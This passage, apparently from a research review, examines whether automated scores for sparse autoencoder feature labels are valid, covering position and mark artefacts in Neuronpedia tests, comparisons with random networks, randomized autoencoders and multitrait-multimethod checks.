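On GPT-2, the rules without n still beat the language models. The result for Gemma, a family of Google models, is much less certain because Neuronpedia had only 27 tests. The 95% interval for the first of these two rules' lead over the language models runs from −0.13 to 0.17. The comparison with the largest count uses the whole test, but the judge sees only five texts at a time. The rule about one stretch needs only one text, so a judge could in principle use it.

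Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks with a published version of the program. This version also reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 tests Chen used. That order depends on n and on the program's random seed, so the match is good evidence for the reconstruction, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version it ran.

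Delphi, EleutherAI's current program for scoring labels, leaves a different clue than older software does. It always marks the same position in a non-firing text, but only 4.3% of firing texts have a mark there. Checking that position, without reading the label, distinguishes the two kinds of text with a balanced accuracy of 0.978 on items that Chen built by Delphi's default method.

### The position of the peak and the order of the texts

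Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth of 17 tokens in 91% of texts where the feature fires. Chen used this pattern to predict activations without a label, giving the ninth token a 1 and every other token a 0. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on the ninth token of 20 texts, on no other token in those texts, and not at all in five more texts. The predictions then correlate with the real activations at 0.89. On the stored texts, the correlation averaged 0.73, which is lower partly because neighbouring tokens are often active too.

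The same trace works for fuzzing, where a rule that accepts a text if its ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. It fails, for example, on one text for feature 4442 whose peak is off-centre. The program's fixed random seed inflates the rule's score, because the resulting marks almost never fall on the ninth token of a non-firing text. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be clear (p = 0.16). The Gemma tests use longer texts in which the peak can be anywhere, so the middle token predicts almost nothing.

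The third trace is in OpenAI's data for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each neuron's file lists the five most activating texts first. Chen's file-order rule predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. On 400 neurons, the rule's average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels. For neuron 5861 in layer 12, the correlations were 0.147 for the rule and 0.036 for GPT-4.

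GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it can't have used this trace. Picking out the most activating texts isn't a fault either, since a label that names their subject should make that possible. The problem is that a correlation over all tokens mixes this ability with a harder one, which is to tell which words within a text make the neuron fire. Chen separates the two:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

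Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share of variance between texts is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the predictions. A prediction that assigns every word its text's average activation contains no information about individual words, yet it has a correlation of η. On the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

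The split can change how a comparison looks. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the same labels and texts, Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this lead came from differences between texts. Jev had no lead when Chen compared ranks instead of strengths.

### Whether the language models used the traces

A rule that scores higher than a language model shows only that a trace exists. To test whether a model relied on the marks, Chen replaced the marks on each non-firing text with those from a firing text of the same length. This removes the trace, whatever its form. Let D be the total variation distance between the marks on firing and non-firing texts, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A rule that uses only the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1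 + D), so when the distributions are identical the limit is 0.5, the same as guessing. The counting rule's balanced accuracy fell from 0.969 to 0.499 after the replacement.

When Chen reran Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main judges in the stored tests, it scored 0.861 with the original marks. With the new marks its score changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so Llama had not been counting marks. Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028, although a quarter of its replies were in a format the program couldn't read.

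The other main judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position of the marks. It accepted firing texts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. Another possible explanation is that texts with an off-centre peak are harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate for the same texts fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. Google had already retired this Gemini model, so Chen couldn't test it with the new marks.

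Traces could also raise scores without changing which features look best. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts with its scores on fresh texts cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The Neuronpedia scores followed the ninth-token rule less closely (0.51). These results did not meet the criterion, fixed in advance, for showing that the trace had reordered the features.

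That is weak evidence that the order of the scores is safe. Chen checked the test by planting an artificial trace in the middle of the texts, but the trace raised the scores and hardly changed their order. The test had no reordering to detect, so nobody knows whether it would detect one.

Chen also checked Paulo and colleagues' finding that an autoencoder with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. Replacing the marks changed the gap between the two by only 0.004, too little to explain the published difference. But Llama's scores were higher for the smaller autoencoder with either set of marks, by an amount within the noise, so Chen's result doesn't confirm the published order either.

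The fresh texts give the clearest evidence that labels matter. On these texts, no single position predicts the activations with an average correlation above 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with *shuffled labels*, where each feature got another feature's label. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both models must have got useful information from the labels. Most of Jev's score came from differences between words in the same text.

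Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts but 0.331 on fresh texts. The drop had more to do with the length of the fresh texts than with the missing trace. When Chen varied length and centring separately, shortening the texts from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, whereas putting the peak in the middle lowered it by 0.006.

### A two-part standard

Chen proposes that a score counts as evidence about a label only if it meets two conditions. If S is the best score that any explanation-free rule from a list chosen in advance achieves on the same items, then

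score with the real label > S

score with a shuffled label ≤ S

The second condition detects a scorer that does well from the text alone. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's texts for 360 features, without any labels, to predict which tokens each feature would fire on. On 100 new features, its average correlation was 0.438, which is 83% of the same network's correlation with labels. It could learn where the peak usually is and which kinds of words tend to activate features, but neither is evidence about any particular label.

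Paulo and colleagues had already used a control of this kind. The median score with randomly assigned labels was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. With real labels, it was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, so on average these scores do depend on the label. Jev's results on the fresh texts meet both of Chen's conditions, since 0.331 is far above the best fixed position and 0.013 is just below it.

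The first condition can reject a scorer even if it ignored the trace. Llama ignored it, but its stored fuzzing score is far below the counting rule's 0.969. Chen accepts this because the standard concerns what a score can establish on a given set of items, not how the scorer reached its answers. The practical solution is to rebuild the items with matched marks, which lowers S to about 0.5, well below Llama's score of about 0.86.

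Shuffling is also a lenient control. Another feature's label will usually be about a different subject, so even a poor label should score higher. The overly broad label "the word stop" from EleutherAI's example would probably pass. A harder version would swap the labels of two similar features. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among such features, and cite work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to tell similar features apart.

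Chen recommends four checks for anyone who publishes these scores:

1. Report the best explanation-free rule next to every score.
2. Cut the texts at random positions, and run the model with its start-of-text token.
3. Give non-firing texts marks from the same distribution as firing texts.
4. For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from within texts.

The start-of-text token matters because GPT-2 treats the first position unusually. When Chen left the token out, most of the autoencoder's activity fell on the first real word, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the token was included.

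The first check takes almost no compute, because a rule that counts marks needs no language model. But its value depends on the list of rules. A low S shows only that nobody on the research team thought of a better rule, and Chen found several of the best ones only after looking at the data.

### Faults of the explainer, the scorer and the feature

Even with clean items, a low score is hard to interpret. The explainer (the language model that wrote the label) may have missed the pattern, the scorer may have misjudged the texts, or the feature may have no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* gives this ambiguity as a reason to measure features without writing labels. *FADE* (2025) keeps the labels but uses four measures, one of which measures the feature's effect on the model's output, to help distinguish bad labels from bad features.

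*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) brings people back into the process by showing an expert 20 texts on which a feature fires, along with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. The expert then places the feature in one of five categories. The first is "well-explained". Two are for faults of the explainer, where it missed a pattern in the spelling or in the context. The other two are for faults of the autoencoder, where a feature fires on texts with nothing in common ("noisy activation") or two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

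Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. In the resulting categories, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Of the failures, 84% to 90% were faults of the autoencoder, mostly noisy activation. If that is right, better prompts for the explainer would fix only a small share of the failures.

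Most of those categories came from the classifiers, which were not very accurate. Kim and colleagues checked the results on 233 features that one of them had categorised with help from a language model. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifiers' scored 0.23 to 0.29. Each expert also found far more autoencoder faults than explainer faults by hand, so the main finding doesn't rest on the classifiers alone. But the system had chosen many of those features because they were typical or difficult, so they are not a random sample.

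Kim and colleagues also sorted the features without the experts, using fixed cutoffs for the scores and for the similarity between features. This method put 58% of the noisy features in the well-explained category and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts identified 67% to 87% in each session. The 58% depends on the cutoff, which roughly half of the features pass. A stricter cutoff would pass fewer noisy features and fewer good ones. Over all five categories, the cutoffs did almost as well as a single expert session (0.36 against 0.37 to 0.41) because they sorted well-explained features and arbitrary divisions more accurately. Combining the three experts' decisions raised their result to 0.62.

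*DECODE* has no category for scorer faults. This matters little for the experts' decisions, since two of them mostly ignored the scores and the third never changed a decision because of them. But the classifiers did use the scores, so a scorer's mistake could make a good label or feature look faulty. Chen's experiments help with this because they keep the feature and the texts fixed and change only the marks or only the label.

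Testing features one at a time cannot reveal some faults. One expert noticed that feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature, 13256. The labels described both features accurately, and swapping them for unrelated labels would probably have lowered both scores. The expert found the arbitrary division only by reading the two sets of texts side by side.

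## Do the scores tell a trained network from a random one?

Shuffling the labels tests whether a score depends on the label, but not whether it depends on anything the network learned, because the network stays the same. Some researchers treat a high average score as a sign that an autoencoder has recovered what a model learned in training. That claim needs a separate control. If it is right, the score should drop when the trained network is replaced with a random one.

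### Null models

A *null model* lacks the property that a researcher claims to have found but otherwise resembles the real system as closely as possible. For claims about learning, the obvious choice is a network with the same architecture and random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to the saliency maps that researchers use to explain image classifiers. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from Gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random.

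The maps that failed had looked convincing. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any network, and these outlines often match what a person would expect to matter.

The outcome of such a test also depends on how researchers compare the maps. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random. The rank correlation between absolute pixel values stayed high, but it fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison included their signs. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks. For example, if a picture contains only a white digit on a black background, almost any map will highlight the digit. Text could cause a similar problem for explanation scores, because it has many regularities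 before any network processes it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for multiple comparisons. Interpretability has similar false positives, and the same correction removes them. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no better than those from a randomised network, which a shuffled-label control would miss. The paper recommends comparing the real result with results from B null models. If none of them does as well, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are enough for p < 0.05.

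### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of test on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- *Trained*: the ordinary model.
- *Re-randomised with embeddings*: random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the original weight matrix. This includes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.
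- *Re-randomised without embeddings*: the same, except that the embeddings and the output weights keep their trained values.
- *Step 0*: the model as it was before training started.
- *Noise control*: the trained model, but with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so the same word never enters the network in the same form twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. The main measure was the AUC on fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Detection gave similar results. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

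The overlap in scores rules out a large advantage for trained networks but not a slight one. The scores of the individual features that Heap and colleagues published for the largest model have a standard deviation of about 0.12. An average over 100 features then has a standard error of about 0.012, so two such averages can differ by about 0.03 through sampling alone.

The scores did separate trained from random networks in some other settings. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference in a single-layer model. Its randomised version had features for single words such as "span" and "file", but they could not make sense of most of its other features. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained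 chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful things in it, such as the word "serendipitous", are rare. An autoencoder is trained to find patterns that are rarely active, and a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Why a random network has features for words

Random weights scramble a network's activations, but they scramble them consistently. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few active ingredients, such as the words present:

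x = Dz + noise

Here z lists how strongly each ingredient is present, with mostly zeros, and each column of D is the direction of one ingredient. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder trained on Wx can still find a feature for each ingredient. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs in small artificial examples that these steps can make activations look even sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

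The noise control had trained weights but no consistent representation of any word, so the autoencoder had little to recover. This is why the control failed even though the random networks succeeded.

It also suggests what the scores were missing. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the *token entropy*:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts used for writing the label. Entropy is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low.

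High entropy alone doesn't indicate a meaningful feature, as these examples from the largest model show:

| Version and layer | What the feature fires on | Entropy | Fuzzing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, layer 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Trained, layer 4 | "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained, layer 16 | apparently house numbers in European addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Noise control, layer 4 | no clear pattern | 0.609 | 0.565 |

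In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, because a label rarely fitted a feature that fired on many different words. Only the trained network also had features with both high entropy and high scores, and an average over all features hides them.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. Its encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers built three baselines:

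- *Frozen decoder*: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. For 200 features from each, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label and then used it to classify 50 firing and 50 non-firing texts. With BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

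The frozen encoder is the most direct test of a label score, because labels describe when a feature fires. The soft-frozen version's 0.88 shows that a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the right directions. It doesn't show that random firing patterns can earn high scores, because the soft-frozen version has a trained encoder.

Even those directions are not entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a trained direction can be 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times something new. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction in the model. After training, it could have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that direction, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 features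 reaching a given direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a feature can be useful without reaching it exactly.

The study also used three measures that need no labels. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Sparse probing* picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. *Causal editing* tests whether changing feature values can change one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK. The frozen decoder's results use the better of two random starts, and the others use the standard start.

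| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Those figures come from different baselines, and neither does equally well on both tasks. Across two language models and two types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal. Still, the frozen encoder's probing result is far above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands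 of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

In a separate experiment they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which of these the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore didn't guarantee that an autoencoder had found the right features, even in a setting much simpler than a language model.

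### Is a correct label for a random feature a failure?

The feature for "record" comes from a random network, but it does fire on "record". Its label is accurate, and the judge used it to pick out the right words. A defender of explanation scores can therefore argue that the score of 0.969 is correct, and that nobody should expect it to show where the feature came from. Heap and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe it faithfully.

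This is a good defence of the descriptive claim as long as the label is correct, but some of the published labels for random features are wrong. One feature scored 0.917 with a label about "physical body parts or objects held in the hand". All five of its published examples contain the word "hand", but three of them use it in "on the other hand". Another feature fires on the fragment "unted", in words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". It scored 0.926 even though it was labelled as firing on "ol". The judge may have accepted the marks because they kept falling on the same fragment. A feature that fires on a single token could be easy to score well on, even with a poor label.

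Suppose, however, that every label were correct. The claim that the features reflect learned computation would still lack support. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a high score = odds before × P(high score | learned) / P(high score | not learned)

If features from random networks are a fair stand-in for features that training did not produce, and features from trained and random networks get high scores equally often, the fraction is 1. A high score then does not change the odds, and treating it as evidence would be an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of error a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Its example is a researcher who can read a concept from a network's activations and reports that the network computes it, when the information may only have passed through from the input.

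The same reasoning doesn't show that trained networks have no learned features, and Heap and colleagues say their results do not imply this. A feature for "black" in a trained network may strongly affect what the model writes, and intervening on the feature could show that it does. Some scores also pass a comparison with a null model. Bau and colleagues tested random mixtures of units, which kept all of the learned information and removed only its alignment with individual units, so the sharp drop in detectors supported a claim about the units.

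Other null models can narrow a claim. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether a result needs more than the information already in them. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer contributes to the result. A partly trained model can show when during training the result first appears.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

Token entropy is one of several measures meant to distinguish features for words from features for ideas. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses another, *token concentration*, which is the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and texts, 30% to 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features had a concentration above 0.5. Many features that seem to track reasoning may therefore respond mainly to particular words.

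Counting tokens is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. A feature that fires on every capitalised word would have high entropy without being abstract, and a feature for an abstract idea might have low entropy if writers nearly always express that idea with the same word. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither a label nor a language model. In random pairs of one feature that depends on context and one that depends on a token, the contextual feature had the higher value 73–84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also examines features that other researchers had used to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Most of the effective features had low values and responded to position in the text instead of harmful intent.

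*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead uses a judge, which reads ten texts that strongly activate a feature and looks for the best explanation. A feature counts as semantic only if one concept fits at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, is enough by itself. This rule would correct one of the misleading labels in the random Pythia networks. The label refers to adjectives describing size, which suggests a concept, but the word "small" accounts for all of the feature's published examples. But the rule cannot catch a concept that is too broad, because the judge reads only texts on which the feature fires.

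A low value on any of these measures doesn't prove that a feature is unlearned, since training also produces features for single words. Comparing a network with a random version of itself doesn't require a definition of abstractness, and it takes little enough computing that many research groups can do it. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on a single graphics processor for each version of the largest Pythia model, and about one hour for the two smallest models.

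## Do different measures of explanation quality agree, and are they distinct?

Comparing a trained network with a random one tests one score at a time, but psychologists also compare measures with one another. If detection, fuzzing and simulation all measure how well a label explains a feature, they should rank labels in much the same order. They should also agree with one another more than with measures of other properties, such as how easy a label is to understand.

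### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske devised a table that shows both kinds of agreement. It covers at least two traits and measures each of them with at least two methods. Suppose researchers ask a language model to rate 200 labels for accuracy and for clarity, and then ask people for the same two ratings. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Accuracy, model | Clarity, model | Accuracy, people | Clarity, people |
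|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model | (0.90) | | | |
| Clarity, model | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Accuracy, people | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Clarity, people | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Convergence is the correlation between the model's and the people's ratings of the same trait, which is 0.50 for accuracy and 0.45 for clarity. These correlations are encouraging only because accuracy ratings from one correlate at just 0.20 with clarity ratings from the other. If that correlation had also been 0.50, the model and the people might have agreed only on which labels seemed good in general.

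When the model rates both traits, accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.65. The traits are the same as before, so the extra 0.45, called *shared-method inflation*, comes from sharing a rater. When people rate both traits, the inflation is only 0.15. Psychologists first noticed the problem as a "halo effect" in ratings. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike found the 0.63 correlation between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices unreasonable.

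In the invented table, the model's accuracy rating agrees better with its own clarity rating than with people's accuracy rating. Campbell and Fiske count this as a failure of discriminant validity, and they found it typical of real tests. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this takes at least three traits.

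Full tables were rare in 1959. Most studies had measured one trait by two methods, or several traits by one method, and researchers can't tell from either design how much of a correlation comes from the method.

### An early table for a small language model

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of this kind for 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. This is early work on a very small model, although the results for GPT-2 small were similar.

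Li and colleagues studied two traits, faithfulness and readability. *Faithfulness* is how much the model's output changes when researchers remove a unit's direction from the activations, or push the activations slightly along it. *Readability* is how easily people can see what the unit stands for. To estimate readability automatically, they took the words that activate a unit most, or the words that the unit makes the model more likely to write, and calculated how similar those words were in meaning.

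The faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures. These figures are Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order every pair of units. Tau is usually lower than a Pearson correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7.

Measures of the same trait seem to agree, and the two traits seem distinct, but the methods differ along with the traits. Every faithfulness measure perturbs the model, and every readability measure in the table compares words. The faithfulness measures also agreed more when they shared a type of perturbation or a way of measuring the change, which suggests that shared methods inflated their agreement somewhat. There is better evidence that input-side and output-side readability are distinct, because they correlated at less than 0.15 even when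 the same similarity formula produced both.

Li and colleagues also tested a simulation score, with GPT-4 as the simulator. Its Pearson correlation with people's ratings was 0.70 for input readability and 0.12 for output readability. The low second correlation isn't a flaw, since the score uses only input texts, but it means that a high score is almost no evidence of output readability.

The simulation score failed their retest standard, a correlation of at least 0.9 between two runs, so they left it out of the table, which now has no measure that grades a written label. The score's 0.70 correlation with people's ratings is still informative. If the score's errors were unrelated to those ratings, its reliability was at least 0.70², or 0.49. But simply comparing the top words did about as well (0.68) and gives the same result every time.

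### Agreement among scores that share a judge

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 labels, including two not yet described here. The *embedding* score uses a small model to measure how close a label is in meaning to each text. The *surprisal* score measures how much a label helps a language model predict the texts on which the feature fires. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores.

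| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | | | |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | | |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Scores can be ordered from those that depend on the exact words to those that depend more on the text as a whole. Scores close together in this order agree well, while those far apart hardly agree at all. For example, a label describing words that connect clauses or indicate movement and progression got an embedding score of 0.74, because most of the activating texts mentioned motion, but a simulation score of only 0.04. In one text, the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and missed the real activation, in "to close down".

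The low correlations may therefore mean that finding the right texts and finding the right words are separate traits, each worth measuring. Campbell and Fiske point out that whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the tester wants to know.

The high correlations are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B judged the simulation, fuzzing and detection tests, and all three used texts from the same sample. If Llama misreads a label in one test, it may do so in all of them, and an easy sample would raise every score. Llama was also the study's standard label writer, and a model may understand its own vague phrasing better than another reader would. Sharing one label makes it harder to tell whether a feature can be explained at all, because a bad label lowers every score even if a better label would explain the feature.

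Shared errors can make two scores correlate more strongly than label quality alone would. Suppose that 40% of the variance in each score comes from the quality of the label, 30% from errors the scores share, and 30% from errors unique to each. The scores would correlate at 0.70. If using a different judge and different texts for each score removed the shared errors, they would correlate at 0.40.

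Measures that use the same texts can also be affected by the same clues. The position clue that Chen found worked for both simulation and fuzzing, so a judge that exploited it would have raised both scores.

For 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge in the simulation test only. The correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. If sharing a judge had been the main source of agreement, both correlations should have fallen. Perhaps Claude was a more accurate simulator, and the reduction in noise outweighed any loss of shared error. The texts stayed the same, so this result doesn't rule them out as a source of agreement.

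Many evaluations use a single judge for every measure. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to test whether a label can generate activating texts, whether it matches known ones, and whether it fits what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. These tests are meant to measure different traits, but correlations among their scores would also reflect GPT-4o-mini's effect on all three. Using a second judge from the same family may not help much. *C²R* (2026) found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, but both are OpenAI models and may well share mistakes.

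Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label writer. In their *intruder test*, a person or a model sees five short texts and picks the one on which the feature doesn't fire. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The table gives Pearson correlations across 56 features of a small language model.

| | Intruder, people | Intruder, Claude | Fuzzing |
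|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, Claude | 0.84 | | |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 | |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The 0.84 comes from giving people and Claude the same kind of test, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms it is closer to reliability than to validity. The correlations of fuzzing and detection with the human intruder test are better evidence of convergence, because both the judge and the task differ. But they are imprecise, since with 56 features the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.27 to 0.67. The human judges were the authors, and each feature got only 10 to 20 of their answers.

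### Changing one ingredient at a time

A better design would vary the label writer, the judge and the texts independently:

1. Two models from different developers each write a label for every feature.
2. Two further models judge every label.
3. Each judge works on two separate samples of texts, neither of which the label writers saw.
4. Every combination goes through detection, fuzzing and simulation.

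Researchers could correlate one judge's detection scores on one sample of texts with another judge's fuzzing scores on a separate sample. A shared judge or shared texts could not then explain any agreement. Repeating the comparison with only the judge shared, and then with only the texts shared, would show how much each adds. Researchers would keep the label fixed throughout to grade that label, and would also compare scores across label writers to grade the feature.

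The table also needs a second trait. Clarity is a natural choice because both models and people can rate it. It would help to include how rare each feature is and its token entropy, which measures how concentrated its activity is on a few words. All three quality scores could agree simply because they are higher for features that fire on a single word, so they should agree with one another more closely than any of them agrees with token entropy.

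The methods could also be more varied. *Circuit Insights* (2025) sorts evaluations into four families: simulated activations, judgements of how well a text fits a label, tests on synthetic data, and tests of the model's output. A test on synthetic data is a good one to compare with detection. A language model writes new texts to fit the label, and the network under study is run on them to see whether the feature fires, so any agreement with detection can't come from a judge's answers or a shared sample of texts.

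The design above would be fairly cheap to run. At the Llama prices that Paulo and colleagues give, it would cost about $78 for 200 features with 100 texts per test, not counting the cost of writing the labels.

No published study appears to have built the full table for feature labels. Paulo and Belrose compare several methods, but for only one trait. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, come closer by covering several traits, with separate scores for what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and the connection between the two. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejudge the last two using the same evidence, so only the judge changed. It agreed with the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80.4% of those about the connection.

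### Making each label compete with close rivals

Correlations across labels show whether different scores rank the labels similarly, but not whether each label is better for its own feature than the obvious alternatives. To test that, researchers can build a matrix with a row for each feature and a column for each label, where each cell contains that label's score on that feature. The correct label should have the highest score in its row.

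This example reuses the six pictures from Oikarinen and colleagues, which show two dogs, a cat and three animals that are not pets. Suppose one unit fires on dogs, another on pets and a third on all animals. Each table cell gives recall, then IoU.

| | Label "dog" | Label "pet" | Label "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.33 |
| Pet unit | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
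| Animal unit | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Recall cannot rule out "animal" for any of the units, but on IoU the correct label wins every row.

The rival labels have to be close to the original, because a shuffled label is too easy to beat. Good rivals include a broader category, a narrower one, a sibling such as "cat", and the labels of features with similar directions in the autoencoder. A researcher could report the margin between each label and its best rival, and the share of features with a positive margin. With five rivals per label, detection would cost six times as much, or about $3,500 for 100,000 features.

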